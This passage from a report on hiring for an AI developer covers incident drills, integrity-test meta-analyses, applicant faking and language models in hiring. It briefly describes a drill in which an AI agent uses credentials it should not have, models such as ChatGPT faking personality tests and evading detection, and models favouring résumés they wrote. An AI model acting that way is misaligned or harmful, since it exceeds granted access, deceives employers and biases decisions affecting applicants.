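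There is less evidence on longer strain. In one study that Jones and colleagues review, 24 soldiers who received no mental training made more attention errors after eight weeks of preparing for deployment, while 60 civilians showed no change. The study received the lowest quality score of the 34 studies in the review. It suggests that a test on the day of hiring could miss a later decline, and that a company should repeat its drills during long periods on call.

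### Questionnaires and samples of behaviour

In a simulator, timed exercise or incident drill, people do part of the job instead of describing themselves. Sackett and colleagues estimate that work samples predict job performance much better than general measures of emotional stability do, but their estimates are for overall performance rather than performance under pressure. Jones and colleagues sort the outcomes in their 34 studies into passing a course, shooting, computer tests and field exercises such as mock captivity. None of these outcomes was measured in a real operation, so the studies can't show how well an exercise predicts behaviour in one.

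There is some evidence that a mild exercise can predict behaviour in a harsher one. In another study in the review, 56 Norwegian navy cadets went through a low-stress interrogation and later a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Those who felt more detached from themselves or their surroundings after the first exercise tended to feel the same way after the second, and they performed worse. Such detachment was also linked to poor performance among 335 US soldiers, but not among 19 sailors. Measures of stress hormones were less reliable. In one small study, trainees whose cortisol rose more during interrogation performed better, but in another, those with larger rises performed worse.

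An employer could therefore use a questionnaire as an inexpensive source of interview questions and give more weight to a drill. A drill takes several hours of skilled staff time per candidate, which is practical for a company filling a few on-call posts but not for a police force with thousands of applicants.

### Scoring an incident drill

Suppose a candidate in a drill receives an alert that an AI agent is using credentials it should not have. Ten minutes later, someone playing a manager asks the candidate to keep the agent running because a customer is waiting. After 20 minutes, a new log entry contradicts the obvious explanation. Before anyone takes the drill, the company writes behavioural anchors, which are descriptions of what earns each score. In the invented example below, scores of 2 and 4 are for performance between the levels described.

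| Task | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the problem | Leaves the agent's access open | Cuts off access after 15 minutes | Cuts off access within 10 minutes and checks that it worked |
| Preserve evidence | Erases the logs | Saves some logs after restarting a system | Saves the logs before any step that could erase them |
| Call for help | Never calls | Calls after 20 minutes alone | Calls within 10 minutes and explains what is still unknown |
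| Respond to new facts | Keeps to the first explanation | Changes it after a hint | Notices the contradiction and changes the plan |

Two raters watch the recording separately, without seeing the candidate's CV or questionnaire scores. They take the times from the system logs and note the evidence for each score. The company averages their scores but keeps both originals to measure how often the raters agree. Military researchers have used similar methods. Jones and colleagues describe instructors who rated marines' decisions on anchored scales, and experts who scored the Norwegian cadets from 0 to 5 on how well they followed the rules about what to disclose.

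Two raters can agree closely and still misjudge a candidate, because both are watching the same drill and a candidate who happens to know the faulty system well will impress them equally. Suppose that 40 percent of the variation in scores comes from general skill at handling incidents, 40 percent from how well the scenario suits the candidate, and 20 percent from rater error. The two raters' scores would correlate at .80, but their average would correlate at only .44 with the average from a different drill scored by two raters. With one rater per drill, the average from two different drills would correlate at .57 with the average from another two, and with three drills in each set the correlation would be .67. If rating time is limited, a company should therefore use it to cover more scenarios, and have second raters score a sample of recordings to check the scoring.

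It may seem better to run a calm drill and a stressful one and score the drop between them. Jones and colleagues define resilient performance in this way, as matching or exceeding one's usual standard under duress. The trouble is that subtracting one noisy score from another leaves mostly noise. If the two scores vary equally, the reliability of the difference is

(*m* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *m* is the reliability of each score, meaning its correlation with a repeat of the same measurement, and *r* is the correlation between the calm and stressful scores. With *m* at .70 and *r* at .50, the reliability of the drop is only .40. The company also cares more about how well the responder handles the incident than about how much better they would have done in calm conditions.

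Drills can also mislead assessors because candidates are rested, expect the alert and know that nothing terrible will happen. Being watched adds a different pressure. Sosnowski and Brosnan describe an experiment in which an experimenter's presence made people more distractible, especially those with a large working memory. A candidate who performs badly in front of two assessors might do well alone at night. Recording the session and keeping the raters out of the room should help.

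Assessors can also mistake familiarity with the company's tools for calmness. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* describes a US military study that gave people practice on flight-tracking tests before using their scores, so that earlier experience would not decide who was judged able to learn to fly. An AI developer could likewise give every candidate a practice session, then test them on a scenario that nobody has rehearsed. It should change the scenarios regularly, because candidates talk to one another.

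### What training and procedure can change

Performance under pressure seems to change considerably with practice, which a single score does not show. In a study of 59 Dutch police officers, included in the review by Jones and colleagues, experience in a specialist arrest unit predicted shooting performance under high pressure better than personality did. Arrest units choose their members, so selection may explain part of this result.

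Experiments provide better evidence. Researchers studied 186 British Army parachute recruits, giving five platoons mental-skills training and comparing them with five others. Over three weeks, observers' ratings of mental toughness rose in the platoons given this training but not in the others. Their recruits also scored higher on the physical tests that followed, although their pass rate was not significantly better. A company that had rejected these recruits for low mental toughness at the start would have treated their scores as permanent, although training could raise them within three weeks.

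In a randomised trial with 203 US marines, those who received mindfulness or mental-skills training did 25 to 88 percent better during an ambush exercise on tasks such as recalling and plotting coordinates. Their results on wider operational tasks were mixed. *Select them well, train them better!*, a paper on German special forces, reports that psychological training improved close-quarters shooting. In their review, Jones and colleagues found clearer benefits on mental tasks than on performance in the field, so an employer should not expect a short course to turn a poor responder into a good one.

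Team procedures can remove some of the pressure. A checklist reduces how much the responder must remember, a second person can deal with managers, and a fixed handover time limits fatigue. Drills can show where such changes would help if the company looks for problems that responders share as well as ranking them. If five out of six responders spend ten minutes waiting for a manager to approve a shutdown, letting responders order it themselves would probably help more than replacing any of them.

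## Integrity tests as predictors of misconduct

Employers that worry about theft, falsified records or leaks can buy tests designed to predict such conduct. Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* traces the first integrity tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s, when the main aim was to predict theft. In 1979, Sackett and a co-author found only six studies of these tests. There are now hundreds of results, but the two largest reviews of them disagree about how well the tests work.

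### Two reviews with different answers

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, collected 665 correlations between integrity test scores and present or later conduct. They put the tests' validity for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance at .41, which would make an integrity test about as good a predictor as a structured interview. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, their 1992 report for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, gives a fuller account of the work. They contacted the publishers of all 43 integrity tests known to be in use in the United States and accepted whatever data the publishers sent, including computer printouts that nobody had written up.

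The figure of .41 comes from a small part of this collection, 23 studies in which 6,674 applicants took a test and supervisors later rated their work. The average correlation was .25 before the researchers corrected it for unreliable ratings and the restricted range of test scores. The results varied across studies no more than chance would predict, so Ones and colleagues concluded that the validity was the same in every setting.

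That conclusion depends on which studies are included. The largest predictive study of supervisors' ratings in the collection had 6,884 participants and an observed correlation of only .15. It can't be among the 23 studies, which had fewer participants in total, and it is too large to be in the group of studies on current staff, so Ones and colleagues apparently had no record of whether its participants were applicants. If they were applicants, including the study would have cut the average from .25 to .20.

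Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) set stricter rules in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, accepting only studies that met professional standards for validation and compared individuals' scores with their own behaviour at work. This left 104 studies, about half of them by test publishers. The table compares the two reviews' averages after correction.

| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
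|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | .34 | .15 |
| Job performance, applicants followed over time | .41 | .18 |
| Misconduct, all studies | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | .32 | .11 (reports by others), .15 (employee records) |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because Ones and colleagues corrected every figure for range restriction, whereas in the second column only the .18 includes that correction. But the gap also appears in the uncorrected correlations. Sackett and colleagues report that the .18 comes from 24 studies with about 7,000 applicants and an average observed correlation of .11. The 23 studies in the earlier review had about as many applicants and an average of .25. If the tests worked equally well in every setting, the average correlation in a second set of studies this large should not have been less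 than half that in the first.

In the later review, integrity tests also correlated at .16 with performance in training and at .09 with staff turnover.

### The dispute over publishers and missing studies

Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of .27 between integrity test scores and job performance in studies by test publishers, but .12 in studies by other researchers. An above-average scorer has a 59 percent chance of being an above-average performer if the correlation is .27, and a 54 percent chance if it is .12. One possible reason for the gap is that publishers release mainly studies with favorable results.

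Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that such a comparison can't prove bias, because other explanations are possible and even likely. Though limited, this objection is fair, since publishers may find it easier than academics to test real applicants, and their studies may cover different jobs or tests.

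The earlier review offers only weak reassurance about bias. Ones and colleagues had no ties to any test publisher, and they found almost no difference between published and unpublished results. But a publisher's study can appear in a journal, and a study that a publisher never released would be in neither group. They also relied on new data from publishers to settle 64 of the 73 disagreements between the two people who independently coded each result.

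Ones and colleagues also objected that the 2012 review covered only part of the available evidence, counted some scales that were not integrity tests, and handled range restriction badly. They criticised it for examining influences on the results one at a time, which can mislead when those influences occur together. In their own collection, studies that relied on admissions of misconduct were usually also concurrent, so a simple comparison can't show which of the two features raised the correlation.

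The publishers responded separately in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They questioned how the reviewers had coded and corrected past results, and rejected the implication that publishers produce biased research. They pointed out that employers usually combine integrity tests with other methods, and argued that the review focused too much on job performance and too little on misconduct, which the tests are meant to predict. They also wanted the review to include kinds of study it had left out, such as those that compare groups known to differ in honesty and those that track losses across a whole shop or company.

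The last objection is weak, for reasons that follow from what the Ones group accepted in its own 1992 report: comparisons of criminals with other people, or falls in a company's losses after it starts testing, are not convincing evidence on their own that a test works in hiring. Prisoners and shop assistants differ far more than two applicants for the same job usually do. A company that introduces a test may also install cameras in the same month, and these could reduce losses too.

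Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) defended their inclusion rules in their reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*. Of the studies from the 1993 review that they could obtain, only about 30 percent qualified. Some of the excluded types of study gave suspiciously high results, with corrected correlations of up to .80 in polygraph studies.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, thought the stricter rules were unlikely to explain the difference. The gap remained when they compared the reviews on the studies most like real hiring, which followed applicants over time and did not rely on their own reports of misconduct. They also doubted that the corrections or chance differences in the choice of studies explained it. The arithmetic supports them on both points.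 The corrections raised the two averages by similar proportions. If both sets of studies were estimating the same value, averages based on about 7,000 people each should rarely differ by more than .03, but the observed difference was .14.

About half of the studies in the 2012 review were also in the 1993 review, which makes the gap harder to understand. A study-by-study comparison would probably resolve it, but neither review documented every correlation it used. Sackett and Schmitt therefore could not find the cause, and they called for fuller reporting and more data sharing.

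### Why .31 does not settle the matter

Ten years later, Sackett and colleagues listed integrity tests at .31, the same as cognitive ability tests. That figure is the average of .18 and .44 (their recalculation of the .41 from 1993), and it falls halfway between them because the two sets of studies had about the same number of people. It does not settle the dispute, though an employer could easily think it does.

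The two reviews' estimates, .18 and .44, differ for an unknown reason rather than by chance, so averaging them makes little sense. If either review is right, the average of .31 is wrong by .13. An above-average scorer's chance of performing above average is 56 percent if the true correlation is .18 and 65 percent if it is .44. Sackett and colleagues also show the uncertainty by estimating that the correlation would be below .05 in one in ten settings.

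The difference between the two reviews' estimates affects which tests an employer should buy. OPM advises that an integrity test can add a significant amount of validity to a cognitive ability test. Scores on the two tests are almost unrelated, so the gain is as large as it can be for an integrity test of a given validity. If the ability test alone has a validity of .31, adding an integrity test raises the combined validity to .54 if the 1993 review is right, but only to .36 if the later one is.

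An employer would be wise to assume a correlation of .18. That figure comes from a review that required more detail about each study, and researchers with no test to sell found even lower correlations on average. A testing programme that is worthwhile at .18 will still be worthwhile if the true correlation is higher.

### Admissions and records

In the 2012 review, integrity test scores correlated roughly three to four times as strongly with misconduct that people reported themselves as with misconduct reported by others or found in records.

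Self-reported misconduct probably makes integrity tests look more predictive than they are, because frankness affects answers on both the test and the misconduct survey. A frank person may admit on the test to thinking that a little pilfering is normal and on the survey to having taken a stapler, while a guarded person denies both. If frankness accounted for a quarter of the variance in test scores and in admissions, the two would correlate at .25 even if test scores were unrelated to what people had actually done.

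Some studies have checked an overt test's questions about attitudes against its own questions about past thefts, so the predictor and the outcome were nearly the same measure. In the Ones group's detailed breakdown, every study based on admissions was concurrent, meaning the thefts had already happened when people took the test. This leaves open whether a score predicts future thefts.

Some results in that breakdown are implausibly high. Among current staff, overt tests correlated with admissions of general misconduct at .99 after correction. Scores on these tests contain enough random error that they could hardly correlate with anything much above .9, so the corrections or the studies themselves must have inflated the figure.

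Records have the opposite fault, because they include only people who were caught. Suppose that a fifth of a shop's staff steal, that a test correlates with stealing at .20, and that the shop catches one thief in ten at random. Nine in ten thieves then count as honest in the records, and the test's correlation with recorded theft is only about .06. In practice, detection is probably not random. Careless thieves are easier to catch than careful ones, so a test of impulsiveness may predict who gets caught better than who steals. This would be a serious weakness for a company worried about careful insiders.

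The most relevant studies are those in which applicants were tested and their later misconduct was measured from sources other than their own admissions. From these studies, Ones and colleagues estimated a validity for general misconduct of .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests. For theft, the validity of overt tests was only .13. They considered whether undetected theft could explain this low figure, and calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise it only to .20. But the records of a shop that catches one thief in ten are much worse than they allowed for, so the true figure could be higher.

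The true correlation with misconduct probably lies between the correlations found using records and those found using admissions, but neither source is accurate enough to show where. Research on young offenders, which Ones and colleagues cite, found that admissions correlate at about .50 with actual behaviour, so they are informative but far from exact.

An AI developer can measure some kinds of misconduct better than a shop can. Access logs record every transfer of a model's weights, even when no one suspects the engineer, so unapproved copies are less likely than stolen goods to go uncounted. The logs don't show whether an employee has photographed a screen or described a secret project to a friend.

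### A recent study of police officers' past conduct

Overt tests include questions about past wrongdoing, on the assumption that it predicts future wrongdoing. Stephan Dilchert, a management researcher, and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2026 study that tracked 6,075 officers at more than 150 US law enforcement agencies for up to five years. The study avoids one weakness of the older research by measuring later misconduct from disciplinary records, complaints and lawsuits instead of the officers' own answers.

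According to Forensic Magazine's *Police Misconduct Often Traceable to Warning Signs before Hire*, officers who had been reprimanded, suspended or dismissed by earlier employers had more than six times the risk of at least one kind of later trouble. ScienceBlog's *The officers most likely to cause problems already had a record* reports that officers with previous policing experience were nearly twice as likely as newcomers to face a lawsuit over sustained misconduct. Departments tend to treat such experience as an advantage.

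The study supports asking about past conduct, but it does not show that integrity test scores predict misconduct. All the officers had been hired, so the sample probably left out applicants with the worst histories. An employer can check a reprimand or dismissal with a previous employer, but not an applicant's opinion of how harshly a company should punish theft. Carefully checking employment history may therefore be a better use of an AI developer's time than another questionnaire.

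### Honesty-humility

Employers who would prefer a general personality inventory to a commercial integrity test can measure honesty-humility, the sixth trait in the HEXACO model. *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2020) combined 27 samples totalling 8,875 people and found that those with higher honesty-humility scores tended to report less misconduct. The correlation was −.35, or −.42 after correction. Conscientiousness was nearly as strong a predictor, at −.39 after correction.

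*The Importance of Being Humble* (Lee, Berry and Gonzalez-Mule, 2019) found a similar figure of −.44. Honesty-humility also improved the prediction of misconduct beyond ability tests, the Big Five and integrity tests. Its correlation with core task performance was much weaker, at .15, and it did not improve the prediction of that performance beyond the other tests. An earlier review by Pletzer's group, *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (2019), found that the six HEXACO traits explained 32 percent of the variance in misconduct, compared with 19 percent for the Big Five, equivalent to correlations of about .57 and .44.

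Honesty-humility looks about as good a predictor as an integrity test when both are compared with employees' own reports of misconduct, although these figures seem to favour honesty-humility. Most of the studies that Pletzer and colleagues reviewed measured misconduct with a questionnaire about the employee's own behaviour, so their results should be compared with the .42 that integrity tests achieve against admissions. The honesty-humility figure is also corrected for random error in the personality inventory, which an employer cannot remove in practice.

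Correlations between integrity tests and misconduct shrink when researchers measure misconduct from records instead of admissions. If the correlation for honesty-humility shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from the observed −.35 to about −.12. That figure is too speculative to rely on, but it shows how much the result depends on the outcome measure. Pletzer and colleagues found a hint of this problem, since honesty-humility predicted misconduct less well in studies that measured the two at different times. Only one of their 29 samples is labelled as applicants.

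Much of honesty-humility's predictive value seems to come from fairness, the tendency to avoid fraud and cheating. Fairness correlated with misconduct at −.52 after correction, compared with −.25 for greed avoidance and −.30 for modesty. In a combined data set of 2,570 people, fairness alone explained 19 percent of the variance in misconduct, while all six HEXACO traits together explained 24 percent. A company could therefore ask a few questions about fairness and skip most of the inventory.

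Another, less favorable explanation for this efficiency is that questions about whether someone would cheat or steal closely resemble questions about whether they have done so. A fairness scale is in effect a short overt integrity test, so it probably shares the weaknesses of such tests.

### From shop theft to leaked secrets

Of the 665 correlations in the 1993 review, 503 came from service industries, especially shops. Few of the people studied could have leaked a trade secret or hidden the result of a safety test. Applying the figures to an AI developer means assuming that the people who would steal from a till are the same people who would leak secrets or hide test results.

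Sackett uses a short quiz to show why such assumptions are risky. He describes five ways of gaining $20, including taking it from a friend's wallet, taking it from a cash drawer and keeping extra change that a shop assistant hands over by mistake. A person who would never touch the friend's wallet might well keep the change. Similarly, an engineer who would never steal a laptop might tell a friend at a rival company about an unpublished result, because doing so does not feel like stealing.

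Sackett distinguishes misconduct that people initiate, for money or excitement, from misconduct that is a reaction to something the employer did. Selling model weights is the first kind and has something in common with shop theft, while leaking documents after losing a promotion is the second. Personality plays a part in both, since some people are quicker to see injustice or to retaliate, but an employer can also reduce the second kind by treating people fairly. Someone may also leak because they think the company is hiding a danger, and a questionnaire about attitudes to theft seems especially unlikely to identify them.

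Hiding a failed safety test is even further from the behaviour integrity tests were built to predict. Pletzer and colleagues define workplace deviance as voluntary behaviour that breaks an organisation's important norms and harms the organisation or its members. An evaluator who leaves an awkward result out of a report may be following the team's norms, pleasing a manager and helping the company meet its launch date, while the people put at risk are outside the company. The usual measures of misconduct could show nothing against this evaluator, who could also answer truthfully that they have never stolen anything and think thieves should be dismissed.

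Ones and colleagues argue that integrity tests should apply more widely. They found that overt tests, although designed to predict theft, predicted general misconduct better. They inferred that the tests measure a broad trait, probably conscientiousness, which would affect behaviour in any job. This may be partly right, but a simpler explanation is that a total of lateness, absence, rule-breaking and theft includes many more incidents than a count of thefts alone, so it is less noisy and easier to predict. If the tests do mainly measure conscientiousness, a company that already uses a conscientiousness scale has less reason to buy an integrity test.

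Publishers who sell to technology companies could also point to the Ones group's results for complex jobs. Integrity tests correlated with misconduct at .68 in highly complex jobs, compared with .40 in moderately complex ones and .43 in simple ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, and speculated that people in complex jobs have less supervision and more chances to misbehave. But the .68 figure is not a sound basis for predicting what engineers will do, because it comes from only 21 correlations and 2,246 people and mixes admissions of misconduct with records of it. Another 300 of the 443 correlations for misconduct could not be classified by complexity because the studies reported too little about the job.

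A test of petty dishonesty can reject the wrong applicants when the concern is serious harm. *Toward a Typology of Counterproductive Employees* sorts employees by the kinds of misconduct they report. One group reported frequent misconduct of every kind, while others mostly wasted time or missed work and seldom did anything worse. The paper warns that tests that ask about minor offences in past jobs can screen out people from the milder groups. An AI developer using such a test could reject a careful engineer who truthfully admits to long lunches and hire one who has never missed a day but would quietly delete a bad result.

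## Getting truthful answers from applicants

A questionnaire works only if applicants answer it truthfully. An engineer who wants a job handling model weights can tell which answer an employer wants to "I go back over a finished job to look for mistakes." The engineer can easily mark "strongly agree" even if it is untrue, and nobody can check. Psychologists call any deliberate distortion faking, from slight exaggeration to outright lies. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe, cites a survey in which 32 percent of people admitted exaggerating their good qualities on questionnaires and 15 percent admitted giving false answers.

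### How far scores shift

People who set out to fake can raise their scores a great deal. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* that faking raised scores on ordinary items by .75 of a standard deviation on average, and by .99 on traits that seemed desirable in the situation. A rise of .99 puts the average faker above about 84 percent of honest people.

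Real applicants exaggerate less than research participants who are told to fake. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability. The gaps for extraversion and openness were only 0.11 and 0.13. The pattern differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants adjust their answers to the job.

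Studies that test the same people twice make it unlikely that applicants score higher than comparison groups simply because they are more conscientious. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, reviewed 20 such studies and found moderately higher scores when people were applying for something. Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014), in *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures*, tested 162 pharmaceutical sales staff when they applied and again after the company had hired them, and classified about half as having faked on at least one scale.

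Exaggeration makes a test less predictive because some applicants exaggerate much more than others, which changes their ranking. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, by Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, compared 80 pairs of samples, with one sample in each pair answering honestly and the other motivated to look good. That motivation lowered the correlations between test scores and the outcomes they were meant to predict by .05 to .08, leaving 64 to 72 percent of their original size. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found average correlations of .17 when little depended on the test and .13 when a job depended on it. In studies that matched the two settings, the figures were .27 and .12.

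Watrin and colleagues found a similar gap between current staff and applicants, but had too few applicant samples to rule out chance. The newer reviews suggest the gap is real. An employer should therefore reduce a publisher's figure by about a third if it comes from current staff. For conscientiousness, this would lower the correlation with performance from .19 to about .13, and the chance that an above-average scorer performs above average from 56 to 54 percent.

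### Who gets the job

Faking can change who gets hired much more than it changes the correlation between test scores and job performance. Suppose a company hires the top-scoring 5 percent of a large pool of engineers on a conscientiousness test. Nine in ten applicants answer honestly, and the rest add two standard deviations to their true scores but are otherwise no different.

| | Nobody fakes | One in ten fakes |
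|---|---|---|
| Correlation between scores and performance | .20 | .17 |
| Share of jobs that go to fakers | 0% | 79% |
| Average true conscientiousness of those hired, in standard deviations above the pool's average | 2.1 | 1.3 |

A faker who is only slightly more conscientious than average now gets a score that only about one in 85 honest applicants can match. The fakers therefore get about four in five of the jobs, and the company loses more than a third of the benefit it expected from the test. But the correlation falls by only .03. Researchers would need about 18,000 honest participants and another 18,000 from the pool with fakers to detect such a small drop reliably.

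The hiring rate makes a large difference. If the company hired half the pool, nearly all the fakers would get in, but they would make up only 19 percent of those hired. If it used the test only to reject the lowest-scoring tenth, honest applicants would fare almost as they did before, but almost every faker would pass, including the most careless.

Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, studied applicants to a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. On the questionnaire's scale for detecting faking, 21 of 162 applicants scored far above the normal range for current staff. If the firm had hired the eight applicants with the highest conscientiousness scores, seven would have come from this group, compared with 19 if it had hired the top 81.

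### The argument that faking is harmless

Some psychologists and test publishers are not worried about applicants faking their answers. *The Effects of Social Desirability and Faking on Personality and Integrity Assessment* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 1998) concluded that the tendency to give flattering answers is not much of a concern in hiring. Hogan Assessments' *Can Job Applicants Fake Personality Tests?* says it doesn't matter if people try. One argument for this view is that an applicant who can work out what an employer wants to hear has a social skill that will also be useful at work.

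Rosse and colleagues accept that this may be true of brief dealings with customers, but not of the work of auditors or bank examiners, who must give the correct answer even when it is unwelcome. The same applies to people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. An applicant for that job who writes down what they guess the company would like to hear is already doing what the company should fear most.

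The evidence that faking is harmless is also weaker than it looks. Rosse and colleagues cite a review in which scores on scales for detecting faking were unrelated to job performance or misconduct, but this means little if the scales don't detect faking. Donovan and colleagues instead compared each person's two sets of answers and found that fakers performed worse than other staff, even in sales, where the social skill involved in faking ought to help. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites several studies in which people who faked in job interviews, or intended to, scored lower on honesty-humility and higher on narcissism and psychopathy. If the same people also fake on questionnaires, the applicants an integrity test is meant to exclude could get some of the best scores.

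### Warnings and lie scales

The cheapest countermeasure is to warn applicants that the employer can detect false answers or will check them. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests*, a review of more than 30 comparisons, found that warnings moderately reduced faking, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Warnings can also work during a test. NeoAcademic's *Combatting lying on personality tests with interactive warnings* (2012) describes an employer whose online test warned applicants who gave blatantly extreme answers on the first page. Fewer applicants then finished the test with such answers.

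Lower scores aren't necessarily more truthful, though. *Warning Against Faking*, a dissertation with three studies, found that reduced motivation to look good did not fully explain why warnings lowered scores. Warnings may also make some honest people nervous, so that they rate themselves too low. A warning should also be true, since an employer that bluffs about its ability to detect lies sets a poor example for staff whose honesty it depends on.

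Lie scales are sets of items about virtues that hardly anyone has, such as never gossiping. People who claim many of these virtues are assumed to be lying. But a few people really don't gossip, and the scale can't distinguish them from liars. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, checked such scales against behaviour in games played for money. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. High scorers should have been more generous than others if they were truly virtuous, or less generous than they claimed if they were exaggerating. Across 41 samples with 8,980 people, the correlation between scale scores and behaviour in the games was close to zero. Lanz and colleagues advise researchers and employers to stop using the scales.

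This result also weakens the ski resort study, because Rosse and colleagues used a lie scale to identify fakers. Applicants scored more than a standard deviation higher on it than staff from the same labour market, so many of them were probably exaggerating. But some of the seven top scorers may have been sincere. When the researchers subtracted the lie score from the conscientiousness score, four of the top eight applicants were still suspected fakers. This correction also penalises applicants who truthfully say they always follow the rules, and safety-critical roles need such people.

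In an overclaiming questionnaire, applicants say which items on a list they have heard of, and some of the items are invented. According to Hogrefe, more intelligent people tend to claim to have heard of more of the invented items, so an AI developer that used this method might reject some of its most able candidates.

### Forced-choice items and former colleagues

Forced-choice items pair equally attractive statements, such as "I check my work for mistakes" and "I stay calm when plans change," so an applicant can't claim both. In the 2023 comparison by Speer and colleagues, faking raised scores by .41 on forced-choice tests and .75 on ordinary ones, and the forced-choice tests predicted outcomes better when people faked. On traits that seemed desirable, scores still rose by .61. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) put the average rise at only .06, but that average includes traits with little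 relevance to the job, which applicants have less reason to exaggerate.

This resistance to faking makes scores harder to compare between people. One engineer might be exceptionally careful and calm, and another careless and easily upset. Both might choose the statement about checking work, because each is slightly more careful than calm. The item shows which trait is stronger within each engineer, but the employer needs to know which engineer is more careful. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) examined 49 samples in *It's All Relative* and found that pairs of equally attractive statements resisted faking better but were more likely to cause this problem. More sophisticated scoring reduced the problem but didn't remove it unless some pairs were unequally attractive. A buyer should therefore ask how the publisher balanced resistance to faking with the need to compare applicants.

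Valone and Meade (2024) point out in *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* that most research on reducing faking covers ordinary traits. An employer worried about manipulative insiders has less evidence to rely on.

An employer can also ask former coworkers to rate an applicant, but Lanz and colleagues note that raters also tend to be too positive about people they are close to, and may judge honesty less accurately than other traits. The employer can reduce the positive bias by choosing the coworkers itself. To get more accurate answers about honesty, it is better to ask "Did she ever skip the approval step?" than "Is she honest?"

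### Applicants who use language models

Applicants can now ask a chatbot for the best answers to a personality test. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) found that GPT-4 faked better than 99.6 percent of students on an easy test and 91.8 percent on a harder one. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 runs of ChatGPT with 100 working adults and found no consistent advantage for the model. But ChatGPT overclaimed less when it was told about the detection methods, and according to Hogrefe it then looked no more suspicious than the human fakers.

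Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025) reports that language models also do well on situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask for the best response. Louis Hickman, a psychologist there, gave OpenAI's o1 model commercial hiring tests for graduates and concluded that few, if any, unsupervised tests would remain safe. Hogrefe reports that earlier models had more trouble with questions about integrity, but employers shouldn't count on this weakness lasting, because newer models are far more capable.

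So far, applicants' average scores show little sign that ChatGPT is helping them do better on tests. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool analysed large samples of real applicants and found that scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Personality scores may have stayed steady because applicants could already exaggerate without help.

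Average scores could also hide a serious problem when an employer hires only a small share of applicants. If 2 percent of applicants used an AI model to raise their scores by two standard deviations, the average would rise by only .04 standard deviations, but those applicants would take nearly a quarter of the jobs at an employer that hired the top 5 percent. An AI developer should expect more of this cheating than most employers, because its applicants know the tools well and may be able to build an agent that completes the test for them. Recording response times and switches between browser windows may reveal clumsy copying, but not someone reading answers from a second device at a natural pace.

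Live interviews are also open to cheating. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills* reports that Fabric, an AI interview platform, found signs of cheating in 38.5 percent of nearly 20,000 interviews, and in 48 percent of those for technical jobs. Signs of cheating aren't proof, and Fabric has a commercial interest in finding them. The developer of a coding exercise could let all applicants use an AI model, as they would at work, but that makes no sense for a questionnaire about someone's own habits.

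### Models that score candidates

Employers can also use language models to judge personality from what applicants write or say. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven models score people's spoken thoughts and video diaries. The models' scores agreed with the speakers' own questionnaire answers at least as well as ratings by other people usually do, but the speakers weren't applying for jobs.

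Results from simulated hiring exercises are much weaker. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, to score 363 people from short group discussions. The scores correlated with personality and intelligence tests at only .07 to .20, and the result for conscientiousness was no better than chance. The model still did better than trained human raters on most traits, so part of the problem may be that a short discussion reveals little about how carefully someone works. According to the paper, the scores are inadequate on their own for hiring decisions. 360info reports that ChatGPT often expressed high confidence in personality estimates based on too little text.

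*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained for the task scored written answers best and untrained models scored them worst. Questions about a particular trait also worked better than general ones. To assess conscientiousness, an employer might ask applicants about a time when they found a mistake in their own work.

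However, an applicant can have a model write that story. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), an experiment based on 2,245 human-written résumés, found evidence that models favour résumés they wrote over equivalent ones. If this bias extends to written answers, an employer that scores them with a popular model may partly reward applicants for using the same one.

### Supervised tests and the 1988 notice

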